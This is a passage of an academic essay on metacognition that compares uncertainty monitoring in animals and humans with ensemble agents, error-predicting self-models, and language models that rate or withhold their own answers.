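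Carruthers and Williams explain Hampton's memory experiment in a similar way. A monkey that still has an image of the picture expects to succeed and takes the test, while one that has lost the image finds the other food more attractive. In their view, acting differently with and without a memory is just part of having a memory. Hampton (2019) disagrees, holding that some monkey metacognition appears to be based on introspection of private mental states.

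People who take these tests often report that they skipped because they felt unsure. Carruthers and Williams give these reports little weight, because people are used to explaining behaviour by mental states and could have worked out the explanation afterwards. Even someone who was aware of being unsure at the time may have skipped because of the uncertainty itself rather than the awareness of it.

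### Comparing skipping with stated confidence

If skipping draws on awareness of one's own uncertainty, people who skip well should also be good at reporting how sure they are. Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2019) tested this with 21 autistic and 22 non-autistic adults in *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading*. They included autistic people because many find mindreading, the ability to work out what others are thinking, harder. Carruthers, one of the researchers, holds that people know their own minds by turning this ability on themselves.

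In the skipping task, each person judged which of two lines was longer or which of two patches had more dots. They gained 10p for a correct answer, lost 10p for a wrong one, and could click an arrow to skip the trial at no cost. In the confidence task, they had to answer every time and then click "yes" or "no" to the question "Are you confident?" Each task had 60 trials that counted.

Performance on the skipping task and the confidence task correlated at only 0.12, which is not statistically significant. The autistic group skipped about as well as the other group but was clearly worse at judging its own confidence. Mindreading scores accounted for about 14% of the differences between people in the confidence task and less than 1% in the skipping task. Nicholson and colleagues conclude that skipping need not involve representing one's own uncertainty, though they do not claim that macaques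 never represent theirs.

The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. With 43 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.41, so a moderate correlation remains possible. The skipping scores were also based on very few decisions. The autistic group skipped 6% of trials and the other group 13%, or about four and eight trials per person. Participants had little reason to skip more often, because even a blind guess earned nothing on average, the same as skipping. Anyone who never skipped scored zero, which counted as poor use of the option, even though never skipping lost them nothing on average.

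Another difficulty is that people could have handled both tasks by judging risk. In the confidence task, "yes" earned 10p after a correct answer and lost 10p after a wrong one, and "no" earned nothing, so clicking "yes" was the same bet as answering in the skipping task. The risk explanation therefore also predicts some correlation between the tasks, and the lack of one may be due more to noisy scores than to separate abilities. The difference between the groups is harder to dismiss because it appeared in only one task, although a small difference in skipping could have gone undetected.

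### Proust's reply

Proust's account, on which monitoring works through feelings, is compatible with a low correlation. She expects the ability to act on uncertainty to be separate from the ability to describe it, and cites experiments that support this. Three-year-olds sensibly skipped hard visual trials, but how well they did so was unrelated to how well they understood other people's false beliefs. In another experiment, children of about three and a half gave unreliable reports of their confidence, yet when they had remembered correctly, they looked longer at the smiley faces that stood for high confidence. Carruthers and Williams see little reason to believe in two separate abilities. They add that if the abilities are separate, monkeys' behaviour is not a first step toward human self-awareness.

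Proust also defends the animal experiments, using criteria from Hampton (2009). These require a main task with right and wrong answers, and a second response, such as declining to answer, that correlates with the subject's mistakes and improves its results. The animal must not succeed merely because one option on the screen is more attractive, because of a cue in its surroundings, or because it notices its own hesitation. These are useful controls against learned associations, but the simple agent that calculates 2*p* − 1 passes them all.

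One of Proust's main examples is an experiment in which monkeys collected tokens on a screen by classifying patterns as sparse or dense. A monkey that made a mistake lost all the tokens it had collected so far. Before answering, it could cash out its tokens. Cashing out led to a time-out, and the monkey still had to classify the pattern. The monkeys cashed out often when they were uncertain. Proust concludes that they were combining their uncertainty with the reward at stake, since a dislike of hard patterns would not explain why they cashed out when they still had to answer.

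This is evidence against the explanation that the monkey merely dislikes hard patterns, but a calculation of risk could still explain it. A monkey with *k* tokens and a probability *p* of being right will lose (1 − *p*) × *k* tokens on average. With five tokens and a 60% chance of being right, the expected loss is two tokens, so if a time-out is as bad as losing one token, the monkey should cash out. With a 90% chance, the expected loss is only half a token, so it should carry on.

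Proust has better evidence in an experiment on rats, because it includes brain recordings. The rats judged which smell was stronger in a mixture, then either waited several seconds for a reward or gave up and started again. They were more willing to wait after right choices than after wrong ones, even when the mixture was the same, so they could not have been relying on a learned average payoff for each mixture. About 20% of the neurons recorded in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, predicted whether the choice was correct.

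This looks like the separate signal that the signal standard requires. It is unclear whether the signal indicates that the choice was right or that a reward is coming here, because the right choice was also the rewarded one. Changing the size of the reward without changing the mixtures would help tell these apart, since a signal about correctness should stay the same.

### Transfer to a new task

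Moving the subject to a new task tests whether it has only learned which stimuli to avoid. A monkey that has only learned to skip medium-density screens should not know when to skip a memory test. If it skips the hard memory tests from the beginning, it must be using something the two tasks have in common.

They could still have a low chance of success in common. An agent that can estimate this chance, *p*, in any task will immediately apply its skipping rule to a new one, so this design provides evidence against Le Pelley's explanation but not against the explanation based on risk.

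The experimenter could train an ensemble agent to decline on levers and then test it in a maze without further training. A fixed threshold on variance would probably fail, because a variance of 0.05 in the chance of winning isn't comparable to a variance of 0.05 in a predicted position. Kirsch found that wider networks can disagree less even in the same task. To pass, the agent would have to convert its predictions to a common scale, such as the chance that an action will succeed.

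### Equal risk, unequal ignorance

Experimenters can also give the subject two choices with the same odds but different amounts of missing information. *Great Apes' Risk-Taking Strategies in a Decision Making Task* reports an experiment close to this. Apes chose between a safe reward and another reward under one of several cups. They took the safe reward more often when they had not seen which cup the other reward went under, which the paper interprets as sensitivity to their own uncertainty. But not seeing also lowered their odds of finding that reward. In those trials they found it 47% of the time with two cups, 31% with three and 24% with four. To match the odds, the experimenter could let an ape watch the reward go under one of two cups and then have a machine remove it half the time.

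Young's two levers allow a cleaner comparison. The agent knows that one lever wins at random half the time, but not whether the other always wins or never does. Given what the agent knows, both have a 50% chance of winning on the next pull. A win is again worth +1, a loss −1 and declining 0.2. The agent can also give up 0.1 to watch one demonstration pull before it decides.

A demonstration of the random lever is useless, so the agent should decline that lever and take 0.2. It should watch a demonstration of the unknown lever, which will reveal whether pulling it wins. Half the time the agent will then pull and win 1, and half the time it will decline and take 0.2. This averages 0.6, or 0.5 after subtracting 0.1 for the demonstration. An agent that tracks only its chance of winning would treat the two levers alike.

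An ensemble agent should pass if its networks disagree about the unknown lever, with some predicting a win and others a loss, but all predict a 0.5 chance of winning for the random lever. Young's trained ensembles would fail because their networks came to agree on a middling prediction for the unknown lever. An agent that passes has distinguished ignorance from risk, but it may represent only that a demonstration would reveal what the lever does, which is a fact about the lever rather than about the agent's own ignorance.

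### Being affected by noise and estimating it

In *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing*, Constant, Salomon and Filevich developed a way to separate two explanations that skipping experiments tend to conflate. Noise can change people's judgments by changing what they perceive, or because they estimate how noisy their perception is and allow for it.

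Participants moved a finger out of sight while watching a virtual hand on a screen. The hand moved either at the same time or up to 200 milliseconds late, in bright or dim light, and people rated how much control they felt on a scale from 1 to 6. Each extra 100 milliseconds of delay lowered the rating by about 1 point in bright light but only 0.6 in dim light. People seem to have trusted their eyes less in dim light and moderated their ratings to match.

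Constant and colleagues then compared two models of how people might produce these ratings. In the first, people estimate their own sensory noise and use that estimate to work out how likely their judgement is to be correct. In the second, they make no such estimate and rate each trial only against others with the same lighting, dim or bright. The second model fitted better for 38 of the 40 people. When people instead rated their confidence in a decision about which of two movements they had controlled, the first model fitted better for 24, the second for 13, and neither clearly for 3. The method can therefore favour either model, but only if the models make different predictions. The dim light was also easy to notice, so people could treat dim trials as a separate situation without monitoring their perception.

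To adapt this for an ensemble agent, the experimenter would compare trials with the same average prediction but different levels of disagreement. On one trial, five networks all give an answer a 0.7 chance of being right. On another, they give 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With the payoffs used earlier, answering seems to be worth 0.4 on both, so an agent that uses only the average will answer both times.

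But suppose the agent is right 70% of the time when its networks agree and only 58% of the time when they disagree this much. Answering in the second case is worth only 0.16, so the agent should decline. If it learned to do so, it would be using disagreement to decide how far to trust a prediction, which would give us some reason to think the number is about that prediction. The experimenter would have to rule out other differences between the two kinds of trial. If the networks disagreed only on blurred pictures, for instance, the agent could learn to decline blurred pictures instead of using the disagreement number. The experimenter could settle this by changing the number directly, as in the tests described earlier.

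| Test | Agent that estimates only its chance of success | Ensemble agent that also uses disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Hard trials in a familiar task | declines when the chance is below 0.6 | declines too |
| Hard trials in a new task | declines without retraining, if its estimates are good there | declines too, if its measure carries over |
| Random lever and unknown lever | treats them alike | declines the random one and watches the unknown one |
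| Same average prediction, different disagreement | treats them alike | declines more when disagreement has gone with mistakes |

The earlier experiments on MAX, VIME and Plan2Explore measured how well the agents explored or performed tasks. The agents could not decline a trial or give up reward for a demonstration, so the results don't show how they would do on these tests. MAX would probably pass the search test, since it would look where its models disagreed. But if it used disagreement the same way to choose between answering and declining, it would favour the trials on which its models disagreed most, which is the opposite of what the monkeys did. To pass both tests, it would need to respond to disagreement by looking when it can and declining when it can't.

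## Adding a model that predicts the agent's own errors

Computing an ensemble's disagreement doesn't involve checking its predictions against what happened, so networks that share a mistake agree and look well informed. An error predictor, by contrast, is a second model trained to predict how wrong the agent's main model turns out to be. Of the designs engineers have tried in exploring agents, this one seems to come closest to an agent that represents its own representations.

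### Learning from recorded errors

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, define epistemic uncertainty by subtraction (the name stands for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction):

epistemic uncertainty = expected error − error due to chance

Suppose a model predicts that a lever has a 0.5 chance of paying, but the true chance is 0.9. The model's squared error is 0.25 on every pull. Predicting the true chance would still give an average squared error of 0.09, because one pull in ten loses. The difference, 0.16, is the square of the gap between 0.5 and 0.9. This excess error can come from too little data or from misspecification, whereas the variance of a posterior reflects only the lack of data.

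With a fixed set of data, the designer holds some back, measures the main model's error on each held-back example, and trains the error predictor on the results. An exploring agent has no data to spare, so it uses each new observation twice:

1. Train the main model on all the data so far.
2. Train the error predictor on the list of past errors.
3. Choose what to try next, using the predicted error minus an estimate of noise.
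4. Observe the outcome and record how far off the main model was.
5. Add the outcome to the main model's training data, and start again.

The agent has to record the error before it trains on the outcome, because errors on data the main model has already fitted would be misleadingly small.

The list of errors also goes out of date. An error of 16 on the first pull of a lever may shrink to almost nothing once the main model has trained on that pull, but an error predictor given only the lever's identity would keep predicting 16. Lahlou and colleagues therefore add inputs that reflect what the main model had learned at the time, mainly how densely the training data covered similar inputs and how much the predictions of an ensemble or a similar method varied. Without these added inputs, the error predictor's estimates were unreliable. DEUP therefore still uses variance, but it learns from past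 errors how much error tends to accompany a given variance.

To estimate the noise, a designer can repeat the same action many times and measure how much the outcomes vary. If that isn't possible, Lahlou and colleagues leave the noise in the predicted error and accept an overestimate of the agent's ignorance.

"DEUP: Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction" describes a test in which an image classifier trained on photographs was shown house numbers, which it had never seen. The rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error was 0.426 for DEUP and 0.381 for an ensemble, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. The two methods were equally good at telling house numbers from photographs. In a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, an agent that used DEUP as an exploration bonus learned faster than three others, including one that used a bootstrapped ensemble.

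### A self-model in a playroom

*Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent built around a similar idea. The agent is in a simulated room, ten metres square, with one or two objects such as cones and cylinders. It can turn and move around, and it can push objects within two metres. It receives no reward from the room.

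The agent has two networks, a world-model and a self-model. In the main version, the world-model takes images from before and after an action and infers the action. The self-model takes the two latest images and a proposed action, and predicts the size of the world-model's error at each of the next several steps. The agent favours actions with a high total predicted error. After it acts, the world-model's actual error becomes the self-model's next training example.

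At first the agent mostly moved itself around, and the world-model's error fell as it learned the effects of those movements. The error then rose because the agent started to seek out objects, which are harder to predict. The agent eventually had an object in view and within reach in 61.1% of frames, compared with 0.40% for an agent that acted at random. With two objects in the room and predictions reaching 40 steps ahead, the agent gathered both objects and played with them together. This practice improved the world-model, which correctly identified the force of a push 51.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% after random action.

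The agent consults the self-model at every choice. If an experimenter fixed the self-model's output at a constant, the agent would choose at random. In this respect, the agent is more like a planner than a policy trained on a bonus.

But Haber and colleagues do not subtract noise, so their agent can still get stuck on things nobody could learn. When it presses an object straight into the floor, the object doesn't move however hard the agent pushes, so the images don't show how much force it used and the world-model's error stays high. The researchers tried a version that predicts future states in a compressed form, but could not tell whether it fully solved the problem.

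They describe the self-model as representing "the agent's awareness of its own internal state". The philosopher Nagel (2023), in the lecture handout *Knowledge and surprise*, cites the design as a self-model that allows "more strategic pursuit of prediction error". Both descriptions are generous in one respect. The self-model gets the same kind of images as the world-model and learns from the errors that follow, but it never receives the world-model's internal state as an input.

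### Three levers and a straight line

Suppose three levers stand in a row. The outer two always pay nothing and the middle one always pays 6 coins. An agent has five models, each of which can only fit a straight line to the payouts. After a thousand pulls of each lever, the best line is flat at 2 coins, so all five models predict about 2 coins for the middle lever. Their predictions are nearly identical, but all are about 4 coins too low.

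An error predictor would detect this, because each new pull of the middle lever adds a squared error of 16 to its list. Repeated pulls always give the same reward, so the noise estimate is zero and the epistemic uncertainty is 16, while the ensemble's variance is close to zero.

Detecting the error does not fix it, though, because no straight line can fit 0, 6 and 0. An agent that used the predicted error to choose what to explore would pull the middle lever forever. Lahlou and colleagues expect neural networks to do better, because more data in a difficult area can change what a network is effectively able to represent.

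Suppose there is also a fourth lever at the end of the row, which pays 10 coins but which the agent has never pulled. The five lines predict about 2 coins there as well, so the squared error would be 64. The error predictor has no recorded error for this lever. It may still give a high estimate if it has learned that errors are large where there is little data, but it will probably give a low one if the agent's past predictions in unfamiliar situations were accurate.

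The alternating coin from earlier is harder. The learner predicts 0.5 every time, so its squared error is always 0.25. If the designer estimates the noise by flipping the coin repeatedly, heads and tails come up equally often, and the estimate is also 0.25. Subtracting the noise from the error leaves zero, as it does for a fair coin. If the designer instead treats the previous flip as part of the situation, the same situation always gives the same result. The noise estimate is then zero, and the remaining uncertainty of 0.25 shows that the learner has missed a rule. A designer who estimates noise from repeats will therefore detect the missing rule only after thinking to include the previous flip.

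*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and Karan, 2025) proves a more general limit. A model that outputs probabilities already implies an estimate of its own error. The paper analyses when a separate error predictor can beat that estimate. Suppose a model gives every lever a 0.7 chance of paying, but red levers pay 90% of the time and blue levers 50%. With equal numbers of each, the model is calibrated overall. Its predictions imply an average squared error of 0.21 on every lever, but the true averages are 0.13 for red and 0.29 for blue. An error predictor that can see colour will learn this difference and beat the model's own estimate.

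A designer could also use the same information to repair the model, by raising its prediction for red levers to 0.9 and lowering it for blue ones to 0.5. The repaired model's own estimates would be right, and the error predictor could not improve on them. Gollakota and colleagues show that an error predictor can improve on a model's own estimate only if the model is miscalibrated for some identifiable group of cases, and that any such improvement reveals the group. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the result to classifiers that may decline to answer. How well such a classifier chooses when to decline depends on how well it predicts its own mistakes.

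### Second-order models of human confidence

Psychologists who model confidence must also decide whether it requires a second calculation. *Metacognition*, a 2012 overview, contrasts two accounts. Adam Kepecs and Zachary Mainen equate confidence with the evidence for one choice over another. Nick Yeung and Christopher Summerfield stress what the brain does after the decision, and treat confidence and error detection as related second-order decisions.

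People can realise a moment after pressing a button that it was the wrong one. They couldn't if their confidence depended only on the evidence behind the choice, because they choose the option with more evidence, so their confidence in it would never fall below 50%. In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, Fleming and Daw (2017) account for this by separating the system that decides from the system that judges the decision. The two are linked, but each has its own information.

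Suppose someone is judging which of two lights is brighter. Her first impression is right 70% of the time and a slightly later one 80% of the time, with independent errors. She presses "left" on her first impression. If the later impression agrees, the chance that she was right is 90%. If it disagrees, the chance is 37%, and she should feel that she has made a mistake. To work this out, she needs to know how reliable her first impressions are, just as she would need to know how reliable another person's were to judge that person's choice. Fleming and Daw call the calculation "computationally equivalent to inferring the performance of another actor". On this account, people could be good at judging their own errors without any special access to their own minds.

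In *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025) propose that felt uncertainty combines the brain's momentary estimate of how noisy a first-order representation is with learned expectations about how noisy such representations usually are. Someone who glimpses a shape at the edge of her vision might estimate the noise at 3 units when experience has taught her to expect 1. If she trusts both equally, she will feel as uncertain as if the noise were 2. On this account, people whose expectations are wrong will misjudge their own accuracy even when the momentary estimate is perfect. Peters and Azimi Asrari cite earlier work by Winter and Peters, in which simple errors in how much noise people expect at the centre and edge of vision could explain such misjudgements. The proposal is still mostly a research programme. Neuroscientists have looked for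 the combined estimate in the brain, but hardly at all for its two components.

Haber's self-model has only the learned expectation. It can predict that the world-model tends to make large errors in scenes like this one, but it receives no signal of how the world-model is doing at the moment. DEUP's error predictor comes closer to having both, because it receives a current variance and has learned how much error usually accompanies such variances. Neither has the separate evidence that Fleming and Daw add about the particular answer just given. These agents therefore have to wait for the outcome to detect a slip that a person can notice straight away.

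### Whether a target defined by error is enough

Fleming (2023), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, distinguishes world-centred uncertainty, such as uncertainty about the angle of a line, from confidence in one's own decisions, which is self-centred. The variance of a lever's posterior seems to be the first kind, and an error predictor's output the second.

Shea's test supports the same conclusion. The self-model's output is accurate if the world-model's prediction is as wrong as the self-model forecast, so its accuracy depends on the content of another representation. If an engineer replaced the world-model with one that predicted objects well and turning badly, the correct output would change for nearly every scene, even though the room stayed the same. The output can also be too high or too low, and each recorded error corrects it.

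A sceptic can reply that the self-model only learns which inputs are hard, much as Perner argued about animals that decline hard problems. The self-model receives a picture of a cone and a proposed push. On this view, it learns that pushing cones has unpredictable results, which is a fact about cones rather than about the agent.

This reply is harder to defend if the world-model develops a fault. Suppose the world-model loses its ability to predict turns overnight. The self-model still forecasts small errors for turning, so the agent keeps playing with objects and is slow to relearn turns. The room hasn't changed, and turns are no harder for an undamaged model to predict, so the self-model's mistake seems to be about the world-model.

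The sceptic can instead read the forecast as *little to learn here*, the kind of content that seemed the simplest reading of MAX. That content is also false in this case, and it explains the agent's failure just as well. This kind of reading gives a better explanation of the case where the object is pressed into the floor. There the self-model correctly forecasts a large error, yet the agent learns nothing. If the forecast means *the world-model will be wrong*, it was true, and the agent wasted its time anyway. Reading it as *much to learn here* makes it false, which explains the waste. So the training of Haber's self-model favours a content about the world-model, but the agent uses the forecast only to find places worth visiting.

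DEUP narrows this gap by subtracting noise. In Fleming's example, a person taking an eye test recognises that the letters look blurred because of her eyesight, not because the world is blurry. Subtracting noise similarly separates error due to chance from error due to the model. I think a target defined as error minus noise is enough for metarepresentation in the weaker of the two senses distinguished earlier, but it does not give the agent a concept of being wrong.

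The reply about hard inputs suggests an experiment, which researchers have run on language models. If a second model has learned only which inputs are hard, an outsider who studied the same inputs and the same record of errors should predict the errors equally well.

### Language models that rate their own answers

A language model can put its uncertainty into words. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, measured this in two ways. In the first, a model proposed an answer and then gave the probability that the answer was true. In the second, they trained a model to predict its own errors by estimating whether it would answer a question correctly before it proposed an answer. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The trained predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task but were less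 well calibrated there.

A model can be well calibrated and still be unable to pick out its mistakes. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. They find that published methods for separating right from wrong factual answers mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They simulated a model with a score of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%.

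Yona and colleagues suggest that a model should instead express doubt whenever it would probably give a different answer if asked again. This is an easier requirement, because the model only has to report how consistent its answers are. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time would meet this standard by expressing high confidence.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), Şenol, Bernard and Liu tested 14 models on 3,000 questions that the models should mostly have been unable to answer. The questions were about invented people and places, events after the model's training, very obscure facts, or a value that the researchers had blacked out in a document. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined or hedged on 86% of them and GPT-5.4-mini on only 28%. But when the two answered outright, GPT-5.4-mini's stated confidence matched its accuracy slightly better (0.63 compared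 with 0.58, where 1 is perfect). Across the 14 models, the researchers found no reliable link between holding back and being well calibrated, though with so few models they could have missed one. The models had to answer without step-by-step reasoning, and the automatic scoring exaggerated the differences between them.

The same experiment shows how hard it is to tell what a stated confidence refers to. Şenol and colleagues told the models to report zero confidence when they gave no answer, but Claude 5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Haiku often reported figures such as 0.95 after declining to answer. The researchers think these figures plausibly expressed confidence in the decision to decline, and they make no claim about self-knowledge inside the models.

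A model's reports about its knowledge can also fail to match the answers it can give. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but responded that it didn't know when the researchers put "Do you know the answer?" before the question. On another question, it responded that it didn't know when asked directly, but gave a detailed wrong answer when asked whether it knew. After training aimed at this inconsistency, the model responded the same way to both forms of each question.

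### The privileged-access test

A model has privileged access to its own knowledge if it can use information about itself that an outside observer lacks. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested for this by training two large models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict whether Llama would answer exam questions correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%.

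Xiao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the track records of eight models. When Llama3.1-8B rated its own answers without such training, its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average. The trained Qwen model's predictions about Llama were off by about 2. As the sceptic would expect, a separate model that had learned which questions are hard, and for which models, did better than Llama's untrained judgement of itself.

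However, models tend to find the same questions hard, which can hide information that a model has only about its own errors. If Llama and Qwen succeed and fail on the same questions, anything in Qwen's internal activity that predicts its own success will also predict Llama's. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own internal activity or another model's as it read the question. On the full set of questions, using the model's own activity gave no consistent advantage.

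Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the model's own activity now gave better predictions in all nine comparisons, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. This advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones, which fits the idea that it reflects whether the model has retrieved the fact. On mathematics, the model's own activity gave no advantage. The difficulty of mathematics depends more on the problem itself, which is available to any model. When they added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, its own activity helped on two of the three sets of factual questions.

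So these models contain some private information about their own ignorance, but not much. Researchers read it with a probe, which does not show that the model uses it. A probe can also compute some of what it appears to read from the model. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes recovered the correct sum more than 90% of the time even when the model's answer was wrong, and the researchers had to ask whether the probes were finding the sum in the model or doing the addition themselves.

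A probe trained to detect correctness may instead detect endorsement, because a model usually endorses its correct answers and rejects its incorrect ones. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected cases in which endorsement and correctness conflict. The probes often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. Across four models, the signal for endorsement carried over between mathematics and factual recall, but the signal for correctness did not. The internal state of these models, like that of the coin learner, seems better described as "settled" than as "known".

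There is better evidence for privileged access in how models explain themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how well a model's explanation of an answer helps others predict what the model will do in related cases. The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The original explanations were more useful in every model family tested. Part of this advantage may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but the explanations from Gemma 3 models, which produce no such reasoning, were also more useful than the replacements. This is evidence that models have private knowledge of how they will behave, though not specifically of what they don't know.

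### Whether language models lack metacognition entirely

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, write that language models "lack metacognition entirely". They say that a language model has no internal monitor of uncertainty or likely error and cannot track how reliable its representations are. In their view, a phrase such as "I'm not sure" is a linguistic construction with no confidence signal behind it. They also argue that a language model has to predict even when a person could refrain from judging.

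Some of the evidence supports their view. The model that named lignite and then denied knowing it gave an inaccurate report of its own ability. A model can also learn from human writing that certain topics call for hedging, and the results of Xiao and colleagues show how well any predictor can anticipate errors by knowing which questions are hard.

But "entirely" is too strong. A language model has to produce some text, but the text can be "I don't know", and Claude 4.5 Haiku declined to answer most of the questions it was unlikely to get right. The probes found internal activity that carries information about coming errors, and on factual questions some of that information was missing from other models. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could answer that a signal counts as a monitor only if something in the model uses it, and the probe experiments don't show whether anything does. Ashuach and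 colleagues propose altering the activity that their probes pick out to see whether the model's accuracy changes. An experimenter could make the same change and count how often the model declines to answer. If it began to decline factual questions that it would otherwise have answered correctly, while its answers in mathematics stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the model uses a private signal of its own ignorance.
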